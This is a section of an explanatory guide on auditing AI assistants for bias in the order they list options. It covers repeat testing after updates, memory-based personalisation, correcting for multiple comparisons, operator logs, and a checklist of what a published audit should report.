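### Updates, personalisation and repeated testing

An audit describes one version of an assistant at one time, so the operator should repeat it whenever the model, its search tools or its reasoning settings change. Weir similarly thought it would be wise to audit the browser screen regularly.

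Fresh sessions make the runs comparable, but many people use an assistant that remembers earlier conversations. An auditor can use test accounts with different histories to check whether the order changes with the user. Some changes will be legitimate, such as putting cheap plans first for someone who has asked about saving money, so the auditor has to compare accounts whose differences shouldn't matter to the request.

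Testing many things at once produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 kinds of product at the 5% level and the assistant is fair on all of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look biased. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by 20. For four plans, this raises the chi-square threshold from 7.81 to 14.3, which the result in the example above would still easily exceed.

Outsiders also have to guess what people ask, because only the operator has the logs of real requests and the order of options users saw. The operator could let an independent auditor examine a sample with personal details removed, or publish how often each company's plans came first. Logs alone can't show why a plan came first, so they are most useful alongside controlled tests.

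### What to publish

A published audit should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat it and disagree with it:

- the stated rule of order, who chose it, and any commercial interest the operator has in the items
- the items, where the list of candidates came from, and why their claims are equal
- every prompt, language and input order, with the number of runs and failures
- the model version, date, settings and interface, and whether search and memory were on
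- the full table of items by places, including how often each item was missing
- the size of any bias with its margin of error, and how often answers changed on an identical repeat
- all the comparisons the auditor made, marking those planned in advance
- for a reader trial, how the program assigned people, what they chose, how many dropped out, and the results for each order
- who paid for the audit, and whether the operator could change or withhold it

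Auditors should also make the raw answers available, with private information removed. Weir shared the file he used for his browser tests, so readers could run the shuffle themselves, and within hours they reported problems with his script.
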